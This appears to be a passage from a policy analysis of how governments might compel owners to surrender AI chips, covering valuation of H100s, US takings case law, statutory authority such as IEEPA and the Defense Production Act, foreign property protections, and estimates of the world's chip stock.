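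The Court of Claims awarded the company 15 cents a pound for its pepper, partly for "retention value", the chance to sell later at a higher price. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected retention value in *United States v. Commodities Trading Corp* (1950). Nobody knew when price controls would end or what pepper would cost afterwards, and paying owners for waiting would have favored those who held back goods over those who had sold to the government at the ceiling price. The Court of Claims had also found that the pepper cost the company 12.7 cents a pound. The government challenged that figure and suspected the company of handing over its most expensive pepper. The Supreme Court held that an owner's costs could not raise the payment above market value.

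| Owner | Asked for | Government's figure | First award | Final payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landowners in *Miller* | Market value, including the rise since August 1937 | $2,550 for one tract | Less than $2,550 for that tract | The first award |
| Cors | $20,000 | $9,000, later $10,500 | $15,500 | $15,500 plus interest |
| Commodities Trading | 22 cents a pound, about $167,000 | 6.63 cents, about $50,000 | 15 cents, about $114,000 | 6.63 cents, about $50,000 |

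### An example with 10,000 H100s

Suppose the government orders a cloud company in late 2026 to deliver 10,000 Nvidia H100s, which the company bought three years earlier for $30,000 each and has rented out ever since. There are at least four ways to value the chips.

The most familiar measure is purchase cost less depreciation. The company paid $300 million for its 10,000 chips, and new H100s still cost about as much. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) gives $25,000 to $35,000 a card, based on listings checked in July, and GMI Cloud's *2026 Cost of Renting or Buying NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Data Centers* (2026) gives $25,000 to $40,000. Both companies rent out chips and benefit if buying looks expensive, so the middle of the range is safer to use than the top. Cloud companies often spread the cost of chips evenly over six years. On that schedule, the company's chips are now half depreciated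 and worth $150 million in its accounts.

A buyer would care more about what the chips could earn. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), that was the rent in actual deals in mid-October. If customers used the 10,000 chips 85 per cent of the time, they would bring in $204 million a year. Assume that electricity, space and staff cost $0.75 for every chip-hour, used or not, or $66 million a year, and that rents fall by a quarter each year as better chips arrive. (These are assumptions, not published figures.)

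| Year | Rent per hour | Income | Running costs | Profit | Value today at a 12% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.74 | $204m | $66m | $138m | $124m |
| 2 | $2.06 | $153m | $66m | $87m | $70m |
| 3 | $1.54 | $115m | $66m | $49m | $35m |
| Total | | $472m | $197m | $275m | $228m |

The expected rent is therefore worth about $228 million today. This figure depends heavily on how fast rents fall. If rents stayed at $2.74, it would be $332 million, more than new chips would cost. If they halved each year, it would be $152 million, and the company would switch the chips off after two years.

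Resale value before the order is the hardest to find, because few sales of used chips are public. SMM, a Chinese price-reporting service, recorded one offer of 3.4 million yuan for a complete H100 machine in *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, but warned that one quote was not enough to judge the market. If the machine had the usual eight chips, the offer was roughly $60,000 a chip, about twice the American price for a new one. American export controls make these chips scarce in China, so the offer is a poor guide to what they would sell for in the United States.

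A buyer would not normally pay more for used chips than the price of new ones, about $300 million. The rental calculation suggests about $228 million, but a buyer would pay less than that because the chips would have to be moved and reinstalled, and some might not work. The value in the accounts, $150 million, is probably low. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports an estimate by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, that rents for every model it tracked were 9 to 143 per cent above what six-year depreciation would imply. A reasonable guess for the resale value is $200 million, or $20,000 a chip.

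After the order, the chips could be worth almost nothing. If the government banned private possession and exports, it would be the only lawful buyer.

| Measure | Value of 10,000 H100s | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase cost less depreciation | $150m | Depends on the accounting schedule |
| Resale value before the order | $200m | $150m to $300m |
| Expected rental income | $228m | $152m to $332m |
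| Resale value after a total ban | Close to zero | More if owners can sell abroad |

The resale value of the chips before the order best fits the rule in the three cases. The pepper case rules out using the company's accounts, because neither what it paid for the chips nor what it has written off sets their market price. The rental figure is evidence of what a buyer would pay, but the company could not collect it on top of the resale value. A payment based on the price after the ban would let the government profit from a fall it had caused, which the Virginia Electric case was meant to prevent.

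### Where the company and the government would disagree

Lawyers for both sides could accept the $200 million approach and still disagree by more than $100 million, because they could choose different evidence. The same EconoTimes report put the median advertised rent for an H100 at $3.53 an hour, compared with $2.74 in actual transactions. The company's expert could use the advertised rent in the calculation above and value the chips at $339 million instead of $228 million. The government would have the better argument, since a willing buyer pays the transaction price.

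The date of the taking could matter even more. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. With three years of use left in each case, the calculation gives compensation of $82 million at the first rent and $173 million at the second. A 38 per cent rise in rent more than doubles the compensation because the running costs stay the same.

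The company could keep that increase under the *Cors* rule, because it came from private demand. SemiAnalysis, which researches the chip industry and also helps AI companies find chips to rent, attributes it mainly to demand for AI services and rising hardware costs. But if the government collected chips in stages, starting with the largest data centres, the companies that had lost their chips would compete to rent what remained, and prices would rise. The government could then deduct that rise from what it paid the next group of owners, because its own earlier orders had caused it. In *Cors*, the government had taken only 5 per cent of similar tugs, so there was almost nothing to deduct. An order covering most of the country's AI chips would affect prices far more.

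*Cors* also limits the hold-out problem, because even the last owners to surrender their chips under a compulsory order would receive only what an ordinary buyer would have paid.

A fall in price before the order would cause the opposite dispute. Suppose Congress begins debating a surrender law in January, the resale price drops from $20,000 to $12,000 a chip by June, and the order takes effect in July. The company would say that the proposed law caused the drop and ask for $200 million. The government might answer that a new Nvidia model caused some of the drop and that it does not have to compensate for that part. Even if the court agreed with the company, it would have to decide when the government became committed to the order. The date was clear in *Miller* because Congress had authorised the dam project, but it would be much less clear whether a president's speech or a bill in committee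 had committed the government.

The government could try to avoid the argument by controlling prices first. If Congress capped the resale price of an H100 at $10,000, the pepper case suggests that the company might receive only $100 million. But the wartime ceiling applied to all buyers and started close to the market price. The law required it to be generally fair and equitable, and owners could challenge it in court. The Supreme Court also allowed for exceptions where an owner could prove unusual hardship. A ceiling that covered only chips, set just before the government bought them all, would look much more like an attempt to reduce the compensation. In the gold cases the Court accepted a price the government had set, but much of its reasoning depended on gold's role as money.

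The two sides might also disagree about whether the government had taken only the chips or the whole machines. Fluence's *NVIDIA H100 Deep Dive* (2026) puts a complete eight-chip H100 system at more than $400,000, or at least $50,000 per chip. At that price, the 1,250 systems needed to hold the company's 10,000 chips would cost at least $500 million new. GMI Cloud gives only $200,000 to $320,000 for an eight-chip server, so part of the gap may be due to the brand or to equipment that only one price includes. If the order covered only the chips, the company would keep the rest of each machine but could do very little with it.

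A working cluster may also be worth more than its parts. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, argues that a cluster's value depends on how well it is running and whether the people who maintain it are still there. She cites a Meta figure that data-centre chips fail at a rate of about 9 per cent a year. The owner would argue that a buyer would pay extra for a running cluster, while the government would argue that it had taken only used chips.

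### A rough bill for the whole stock

At $20,000 each, every million H100s would cost the government $20 billion. The number of chips is harder to estimate because nobody has a complete register of them. For illustration, the table uses the same invented stock of ten million H100-equivalents as the first section and places half of them in the United States.

| Stock | At $15,000 each | At $20,000 each | At $30,000 each |
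|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $15bn | $20bn | $30bn |
| 5 million (assumed US stock) | $75bn | $100bn | $150bn |
| 10 million (assumed world stock) | $150bn | $200bn | $300bn |

These totals are probably too low for newer chips. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the hourly rent on 28 November at $2.95 for an H100 and $6.88 for an H200. The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same processing speed, so it counts as roughly one H100-equivalent. If resale prices differed in the same proportion as rents, ten million H200s would cost about $470 billion.

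Published rental prices are less consistent for newer chips. EconoTimes gave $9.52 an hour for the B200, the generation after the H200, while SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* listed it at $3.68. The two may use different dates and methods, but a court setting compensation would have to choose between figures like these.

Each government would pay for the chips in its own territory, and the American rules on compensation would apply only to the American share of the world total.

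Paying $100 billion for the assumed US stock would be a large expense, but companies already spend sums on this scale. Tom's Hardware's *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* reports that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, is raising $43 billion to obtain chips for its data centres, a little less than half the cost of the US stock.

Compensation would cost far more than the government could spend from existing emergency funds. In *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, Dodge (2024) proposes that the president use that act, a 1950 law on supplies for national defence, to buy chips for a public computing service. The act's fund cannot hold more than $750 million, not counting money Congress has added in the current year. That would buy 37,500 chips at $20,000 each, or less than 1 per cent of the assumed US stock. Congress would therefore have to vote for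 the money.

The government might also have to pay more than once. If new chips remained legal to buy, owners could spend their compensation on replacements, as many Australians did after the gun buyback. A later order would then have to cover those chips too.

### Who would bear the other losses?

An owner who surrendered a data centre's chips would still have the building, the cooling equipment and a contract for electricity. Under the usual rule, the government pays for what it takes, not for losses that result from the taking. The wartime shipping law in Cors's case expressly ruled out payment for "consequential damages".

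Suppose the company with 10,000 H100s owns a data centre worth $120 million, which would sell for only $80 million without the chips. It must also pay $8 million a year for electricity for another five years, whether or not it uses the power. If it can't resell the power, it loses $200 million on the chips, $40 million on the building and $40 million on electricity, or $280 million in total. Compensation for the chips alone would cover about 71 per cent of that. If many other data centres lost their chips in the same month, the building would probably sell for even less.

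The company's best argument for more comes from *Miller*. When the government takes part of a single piece of land, it must also pay for any fall in the value of the rest, which lawyers call severance damage. The company could argue that the chips and the building are one property because the building was designed for them. But this rule about land is hard to apply to computers that workers can unplug and remove. The argument would be even weaker for a company that rents space in someone else's data centre.

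The company's power suppliers and customers would probably have no claim against the government. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government requisitioned a steel mill's entire output, which left a customer unable to buy steel it had contracted for at a low price. The Court held that the government had taken the steel but not the customer's contract. A startup that had rented 500 of the company's chips for a year at a low price could likewise lose that deal without compensation.

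A company might also be owed compensation for chips it had ordered but not yet received. In *Brooks-Scanlon Corp. v. United States* (1924), the government had requisitioned a ship under construction and taken the buyer's place in the contract. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the government had taken the buyer's rights, and that compensation was not limited to what the buyer had paid so far. If the government took over a chip order on which a company had paid a 10 per cent deposit, it might owe more than the deposit, since the right to buy at the old price could have become valuable.

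The size of the payment would also matter to lenders, because companies increasingly borrow against their chips. A lender with a claim on the chips would normally have a claim on the compensation too. If a company owed $180 million and the government paid $200 million, the lender would get its money back and the company would keep $20 million. If a court set the payment at $150 million, the lender could pursue the company for the remaining $30 million.

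The lender might not be able to do that if the borrower owned nothing else. Exame's *Como chips de IA viraram lastro para empréstimos e dívidas bilionárias* (2026) describes a loan of up to $8.5 billion arranged by CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. The borrower is a separate company that owns the chips and repays the loan with income from a contract with Meta. Meta's payments depend on the agreed capacity being available, so they could stop if the government collected the chips. The compensation might then be the only large sum left to repay the lenders.

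SpaceX's deal puts more of the risk on the user. A separate trust will own the chips, and SpaceX must pay rent for five years even if the chips break or become obsolete. If the lease also requires rent after a government seizure, SpaceX could have to keep paying for chips it no longer has while the trust receives the compensation.

Lenders already find AI chips hard to value. Chuang and Liu, in *Banks chase risky chip loans*, quote a finance lawyer who warns of "rapid depreciation, technology obsolescence and volatile rental rates". If lenders thought a surrender order was likely, they would probably lend less against each chip or charge more interest, so owners would bear some of the cost before any order took effect.

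Congress could pay for some of these losses, as Canada did when it paid businesses an extra C$250 a gun. Covering the losses on the building and the electricity would raise the payment to the company with 10,000 H100s by 40 per cent.

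## Who has the legal power to order AI chips surrendered?

Congress could order owners of AI chips to surrender them, but under current law a president acting alone almost certainly could not. The statute Roosevelt used in 1933 still exists, but Congress has since limited it to wartime, and the powers Congress gave presidents for other emergencies mostly concern foreign property. Legislatures in other countries could also order a surrender, and some would have more freedom than Congress to decide what to pay.

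### How Congress withdrew the 1933 power

Roosevelt relied on section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Congress had passed in October 1917 to restrict commerce with Germany and its allies. Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024) trace how the section grew in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, a history written for Congress. The original section let the president regulate or prohibit foreign exchange dealings, exports of gold and silver, and transfers of credit or property between the United States and other countries. It excluded credit transactions wholly within the country and did not cover gold that people kept at home.

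Roosevelt cited this section when he closed the banks on 6 March 1933, although the country was at peace and most of the transactions he stopped were domestic. Herbert Hoover had considered the same step a few days earlier, but his attorney general had warned him that there was only a "shoe string" to support it. Congress made the action lawful three days later with the Emergency Banking Act, which the House passed after 38 minutes of debate, with no copies of the bill to read. The act extended section 5(b) to any national emergency the president declared, and to the hoarding of gold and silver.

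In December 1941 Congress also let the president "vest" foreign property, or take permanent title to it. Presidents kept using the section long after the war. Eisenhower and Kennedy relied on Roosevelt's 1933 emergency to keep the gold rules in force, and in 1974 a Senate committee found that the country had technically been in a state of emergency for 41 years.

Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which set rules for declaring and ending emergencies. In 1977 it also confined section 5(b) to wartime and passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) for peacetime emergencies. Even in a declared war, section 5(b) would not give a president the same power over chips that Roosevelt had over gold. Its domestic powers cover gold, silver, currency and banking, and it applies to other goods only when a foreign country or foreign national has an interest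 in them.

### What IEEPA allows

To use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or in substantial part from abroad. The president may then block, prohibit or "direct and compel" almost any dealing in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, including holding, using or transferring it. Anyone who wilfully disobeys risks up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

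Some of this wording would suit a surrender order, since Roosevelt defined hoarding as "withdrawal and withholding" and both words are in IEEPA's list. But the foreign-interest condition excludes most American owners. If Americans own the company with 10,000 H100s, lend to it and rent its chips, IEEPA does not apply. If a Singapore firm rents 500 of the chips, government lawyers could argue that a foreign national has an interest in those 500, since courts have read "any interest" broadly in sanctions cases. They would find it much harder to argue that the lease gave the president control of the other 9,500. The Senate report on the 1977 act also stated that Congress was not granting power to "regulate purely domestic economic transactions".

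Blocking property also leaves title with the owner, who cannot use or sell it without permission. A president can take title only under a clause that Congress added in 2001, after the September 11 attacks. The United States must be engaged in armed hostilities or have come under foreign attack, and the president can take property only from foreign persons, organisations or countries that planned, aided or took part in the hostilities. Casey and colleagues know of one use, on 20 March 2003, when George W. Bush took Iraqi government assets as the invasion of Iraq began. Of these, $1.9 billion went to the occupation authority. A president could probably freeze chips in Virginia that belonged to a Chinese state company, but could not take them permanently unless there was fighting.

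IEEPA is much more useful against new chips. A Taiwanese manufacturer owns its chips until it sells them, so a president could ban their import. That would make it harder for owners to replace chips they had given up, though it would not stop sales from factories in the United States.

### What the tariff ruling implies

On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under IEEPA. The government had argued that the power to "regulate" importation included the power to tax it. Six justices disagreed, noting that the act uses nine verbs to list the president's powers and mentions neither tariffs nor duties, that Congress grants taxing power expressly when it means to, and that no earlier president had found such a power in IEEPA.

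Three of the six, led by Chief Justice Roberts, also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which a president who claims a power of great economic importance must show that Congress clearly granted it. They refused to exempt emergency laws from the doctrine. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case, so the use of the doctrine did not have a majority.

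The statute's wording would support a surrender order better than it supported tariffs. An order to deliver chips does "direct and compel" a "transfer", whereas the listed powers don't clearly cover a tariff. The 2001 clause weakens the argument, because Congress would have had no reason to write a separate power of confiscation with such narrow conditions if the president could already compel owners to transfer property to the government. The majority reasoned similarly that a very broad reading of "regulate" would make the other eight verbs pointless.

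The government could also cite the 1933 gold recall as a precedent, whereas it had none for tariffs of this kind. But the majority in the tariff case would not interpret IEEPA by tracing its meaning through earlier versions of the 1917 act. And in Campbell's case, Judge Woolsey held that even the 1933 wording did not let the president himself order owners to give up their gold.

### The Defense Production Act

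Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, shortly after North Korea invaded the South. Title I lets the president make companies accept defence orders and fill them before other orders. It also lets him allocate materials by deciding who receives them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without causing real hardship in the civilian market.

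Section 102, on hoarding, is the closest to the language of 1933. It forbids people to accumulate a material that the president has designated as scarce if they take more than they reasonably need for business or home use, or if they intend to resell it above market prices. The maximum fine is $10,000, the same as for hoarding gold, but the maximum prison term is one year instead of ten.

Trump invoked this section for medical supplies on 23 March 2020. A week later, FBI agents found a Brooklyn dealer holding about 192,000 N95 masks. The health department used the act to order him to hand them over, sent them to medical workers, and promised to pay him their value before the Covid pandemic. Under the *Cors* ruling, he might have had a claim to some of the pandemic price rise.

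Few chip owners would count as hoarders under section 102. A cloud company that rents out its chips 85 per cent of the time is using them for business. A firm storing chips in a warehouse while it waits for a power connection would be easier to accuse of hoarding. But forcing owners to retire chips permanently would conflict with the section's purpose, which is to get scarce goods to people who will use them.

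The original act also let the president requisition property. Congress let that power lapse in 1953, along with the power to set prices, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A permanent section of the act now bars price controls unless Congress approves them by joint resolution. Without that approval, the president could not use the act to cap the price of an H100 before buying the chips, as the government had done with pepper.

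Most of the Defense Production Act is temporary, which makes it a poor basis for a long programme. Those provisions lapsed on 30 September 2025, and agencies could not issue new priority contracts during the lapse, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. Congress renewed them that November, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gives 30 September 2026 as the next expiry date. A stopgap law extended some expiring programmes to 11 December, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026), and may have included this one. The government evidently treats the act as still in force, because Trump used it on 22 October to support oil production, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production,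 refining*.

A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would renew the Defense Production Act for five years but restrict Title I's priority powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The bill would also limit the president's control over civilian distribution of any material to one year, plus one extension of up to 180 days, so an order could keep chips out of the market for about 18 months at most.

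### Could the act be used to acquire chips?

Dodge argues that the president could get chips for a public cloud under the act in two ways. Title III allows purchases of "an industrial resource or a critical technology item, for Government use or resale". Title I would give the government priority over other buyers of chips that manufacturers were already selling. Title III purchases above $50 million need an act of Congress, but the president can waive that limit in a national emergency or to avert a shortfall that would severely impair national defence. Dodge notes that presidents often use such waivers.

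This is a plausible argument for buying new chips, but a much weaker one for taking chips from people who already own them, because a Title III purchase needs a willing seller. A priority order can bind an unwilling seller, but the Commerce Department's rules allow a company to reject an order for something it does not supply. Unlike the Brooklyn dealer, who sold masks, a cloud company sells the use of its chips and keeps the hardware.

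Another problem is that Title III exists to create, protect or expand industrial capacity. Buying chips for a public cloud would do that, but buying them to shred would reduce capacity. To justify the purchase, the president would also have to declare a shortage that the programme would make worse.

The government could more plausibly order computing time. If it placed a priority order for all the capacity of the company with 10,000 H100s, the company would have to displace its other customers, and a permanent section of the act would protect it from their claims for damages. At the October rent of $2.74 per chip per hour, a year of round-the-clock use would cost about $240 million, more than the $200 million the chips might fetch if sold. The order could keep the chips from being used in a dangerous training run, but if the government did not intend to use the computing time, the order would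 be hard to justify as a defence need.

The Defense Production Act's powers to gather information are more promising. In October 2023 President Biden used them to require companies to report their largest training runs and computing clusters. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A future president could try to use these powers again to collect part of a chip register, although companies might argue that Congress meant them for industry surveys, not permanent reporting.

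An older law, section 706 of the Communications Act, seems to go further. It lets a president who has proclaimed a state or threat of war close any "facility or station for wire communication" and remove its equipment. Congress extended the section to wire communications in 1942, with telephone and telegraph networks in mind. A data centre sends information over cables, but after the tariff ruling a court would probably doubt that Congress meant the section to give presidents power over the AI industry.

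### Seizure without a statute

In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike and President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. The requisition power was still in force, but government lawyers thought its procedure too slow and cumbersome, so they argued that the Constitution gave the president enough authority. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorised the seizure.

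Courts now rely mainly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson thought the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against Congress's will. A president who seized chips would probably be in the weakest position, because Congress let the requisition power expire, confined section 5(b) to wartime, and limited confiscation under IEEPA to the property of foreign enemies.

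A government lawyer could answer that letting a power lapse is different from forbidding it. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld President Carter's agreement to transfer frozen Iranian assets and suspend Americans' claims against Iran, partly because Congress had long accepted similar settlements. But in the tariff case the Court called that ruling exceedingly narrow. Congress also has no comparable history of accepting presidential seizures of Americans' computers.

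Chip owners would face a worse risk than the steel companies did. The steel mills kept running under their own managers and went back to the companies after the ruling. If officials shredded chips before a court could stop them, the owners could not get them back, and might have no claim to compensation because the seizure was unauthorised.

A president can avoid these questions if the company agrees. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* contrasts Truman's seizure with the 9.9 per cent stake in Intel that the government acquired in August 2025 with the board's approval. Companies that consent rarely sue, even if they felt pressured. A cloud company that depended on federal contracts might give up some chips on similar terms, but the many owners who want nothing from the government would have no reason to.

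### What a new law would have to contain

*"OK Google" Play the National Anthem* (Rudy 2021) proposes a law that would let the government seize technology when a company refuses to sell it. Rudy, a lawyer in the US Marine Corps, would model the law on the Declaration of Taking Act, which lets the government acquire land quickly. The government files a declaration in court and deposits its own estimate of the price. It then owns the land at once, and the court settles the final price later. The government used this procedure for the land in *Miller*.

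Under this procedure, the government might deposit $150 million for the company's 10,000 H100s and collect them that week. If the court later valued the chips at $200 million, the government would owe another $50 million plus interest. The company might wait years for that remainder, as Cors did for part of his money, but it would not have to wait for the first $150 million. A dispute about value could not delay collection of the chips.

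Rudy wrote about acquiring a few valuable technologies from large firms unwilling to sell. A law to retire chips held by thousands of owners would need more.

| Provision | Problem it would address |
|---|---|
| An express power to order delivery, given to a named official | The orders in the Campbell and tariff cases failed for lack of one |
| A definition based on total computing capacity | No clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips |
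| A duty to register before the surrender deadline | Officials need an accurate count and a list of owners |
| A fixed date for valuing the chips | Debate about the law would itself lower their price |
| Money for compensation | Existing funds would cover less than 1 per cent of the assumed US stock |
| Controls on buying replacements | Owners could spend the compensation on new chips |
| A right to sue without risking the penalties | Owners should not have to break the law to test it |

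The money would probably be the hardest part to get through Congress. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for all uses of the Defense Production Act since 2020. Buying the assumed stock of five million chips at $20,000 each would cost $100 billion, more than seven times that amount. The bill before the House would raise the limit on the act's fund from $750 million to $2 billion, enough to buy 100,000 chips, or 2 per cent of the stock.

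Registration should be easier for chips than it was for gold. Individuals can still raise Campbell's Fifth Amendment objection to self-incrimination, but corporations, which own most large clusters, cannot.

State legislatures could also order a surrender, because states have a general power to ban harmful property and to take property for public use. An owner could easily avoid a single state's order by moving the chips to a neighbouring state before the deadline.

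### Property guarantees in other countries

The Australian Constitution allows the federal parliament to acquire property only "on just terms". As in the United States, whether the government must pay depends largely on whether someone gains the property. In 2012 Australia's High Court upheld a law that required plain packaging for cigarettes and stopped tobacco companies from using most of their trademarks. Most of the judges held that the law acquired nothing, because neither the government nor anyone else gained property from it. An Australian order to deliver chips would therefore require just terms, while an order to destroy them might not.

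Australia's constitutional guarantee of compensation does not bind its states. In *Durham Holdings* (2001), the High Court let stand a New South Wales scheme that took private coal and capped the compensation. The states passed the 1996 gun bans, so the payments to gun owners were at least partly a political choice.

In Britain, owners can rely on the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the "peaceful enjoyment" of possessions. Several gun dealers complained to the European Court of Human Rights about the 1997 handgun ban, under which the government paid them for their guns but not for lost business. In *Ian Edgar (Liverpool) Ltd v United Kingdom* (2000), the court rejected one dealer's complaint without a full hearing. It held that future income is not a possession, and that Parliament had struck a fair balance, partly because it had compensated owners for the guns themselves.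 The court rejected similar complaints later that year.

This suggests that a British cloud company would receive some compensation for its chips but none for lost rental income. The payment might also be below market value. In *Lithgow v United Kingdom* (1986), which concerned nationalised shipbuilding and aircraft companies, the court accepted that a state carrying out a major economic reform may pay less than the full price.

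Parliament can also change the rules after property has been taken or destroyed. In *Burmah Oil v Lord Advocate*, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the government owed compensation for oil installations the army had destroyed in 1942 to keep them from the Japanese, although the American owners in *Caltex* had lost on similar facts. Parliament then passed the War Damage Act 1965, which retrospectively cancelled the right to payment. The Human Rights Convention would make that harder today, but British courts still cannot strike down an act of Parliament.

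Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms does not guarantee property rights. Judges presume that a law which takes property also provides for payment, but Parliament can override that presumption with clear wording. The government's payments for banned guns are therefore a matter of policy. The case in the Supreme Court of Canada is instead about whether the cabinet had the power to ban these guns by regulation. The Criminal Code bars the cabinet from prohibiting guns that it considers reasonable for hunting or sport. A cabinet order against AI chips would face a similar challenge unless Parliament had passed a law that clearly covered them.

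China matters more than any of these countries for the plans of 2025 and 2026, because the plans depend on its cooperation. Its constitution allows the state to expropriate or requisition private property in the public interest, according to law and with compensation, and its National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 provides for requisitioning civilian equipment. Chinese courts do not strike down laws for breaching the constitution. The government would therefore have little legal difficulty collecting chips, but foreign partners would have little independent evidence that it had done so.

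### Foreign owners and investment treaties

Investment treaties often give foreign companies a further protection that local ones lack. Under most of these treaties, a government may expropriate a foreign investor's property only for a public purpose, without discrimination and with prompt payment of its market value. The investor can usually take a claim to international arbitrators instead of the local courts.

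Investment treaties can leave foreign owners better off than citizens. If Canada passed a law that clearly required companies to surrender their chips for nothing, a Canadian company would probably have no remedy, but a Chinese-owned company could claim the chips' market value under the investment agreement between Canada and China, in force since 2014. Such a treaty would matter less in the United States, because the Fifth Amendment already protects foreign owners' property there. The United States has no investment treaty with China, though investors from Singapore and South Korea can use their countries' trade agreements with the United States.

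Governments would probably answer that the order was necessary for their security, which many treaties accept as a defence. The trade agreement between the United States and South Korea is unusual in requiring arbitrators to find that the security exception applies if either government invokes it. Other treaties leave more to the arbitrators. India cancelled a contract for satellite capacity in 2011, saying that it needed the radio spectrum for defence and other public purposes. In *CC/Devas v India* (2016), most of the tribunal decided that security needs justified taking 60 per cent of the spectrum, and that India had to compensate the foreign investors for the other 40 per cent. A tribunal might divide a chip seizure in the same way, for example by excusing payment for the largest training clusters but not for chips that ran a hospital's software.

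### Why a chip treaty would need national laws

An international agreement to retire or monitor chips would create duties for governments. The draft agreement by MIRI researchers, for example, would not by itself give officials the right to enter a company's building and remove its equipment.

In Britain, Canada and Australia, a treaty does not change domestic law until parliament passes an act to carry it out. In the United States, some treaties take effect as domestic law directly, but the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that others do not until Congress legislates. A chip treaty would almost certainly need legislation, because only Congress can create criminal penalties and provide the money. A treaty also could not remove an owner's right to compensation, because the Constitution overrides treaties.

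The Chemical Weapons Convention, which sends international inspectors into private factories, requires each member to pass criminal laws that apply to its own people and companies. The United States ratified it in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998. That law created offences, set rules for inspections and allowed companies to sue the US government if an international inspector took their property. A chip treaty would need similar protection for companies, since inspectors from a rival country might damage equipment or learn trade secrets.

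Congress took about 18 months to pass a law implementing the chemical weapons treaty, but MIRI's draft treaty gives governments 120 days to find and move their chip clusters. To meet that deadline, each country would have to pass its own law before MIRI's treaty took effect.

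## What share of AI chips would a surrender order reach?

Even with a clear law, a government would collect only the chips that it could find or that owners chose to hand over. A few companies own most of the world's AI chips, so the chips should be easier to collect than gold or guns. But if owners had complied at the rates seen in the gold recall and the gun buybacks, a worldwide order at the end of 2025 would have brought in 61 to 89 per cent of AI computing power. The remaining 2.2 million to 7.8 million H100-equivalents would have been at least four times the capacity of one of the largest AI data centres.

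### How many AI chips are there?

The best public estimates come from the research organisation Epoch AI, which puts total AI chip sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. It assumes that chips take about three months to go into service, so about 16 million were probably running at that point.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* starts its count from what chip companies tell investors. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch splits the revenue between chip models, divides by each model's estimated price, and checks the result against shipment figures that Nvidia has released. Its estimates for particular chips and quarters are typically uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and those for Amazon's own chips are the weakest. The count covers only five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and includes chips that owners have since scrapped. Neither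 limitation changes the total much, because these five make most AI chips and sales have grown so fast that most chips are new.

That growth is a bigger problem for anyone drafting an order. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If capacity grew at that pace throughout 2026, the 20 million would become about 52 million by the end of the year. Before Australia's buyback, gun imports added less than 2 per cent a year to the country's stock.

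The unit also hides differences between chips. Epoch divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit calculations by that of an H100, so Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. This measure suits training better than inference, which means running finished models. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* notes that the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has about 15 per cent of the arithmetic power of an H200 but may be better than an H100 at inference. A Russian report on Epoch's work, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), says that, by Epoch's model, one of Nvidia's newest chips, the GB300, can serve eight times as many AI agents as an H200. That gap is much larger than the difference in their 8-bit speeds. Owners who surrendered their oldest chips first could therefore reach a respectable compliance rate and keep most of their capacity to run AI systems.

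### Who owns them?

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia says its biggest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch divides that half between the companies using analysts' estimates and each company's equipment spending, then adds the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. The main weakness is that the analysts' estimates are mostly from 2024, so the split for 2025 is partly an extrapolation.

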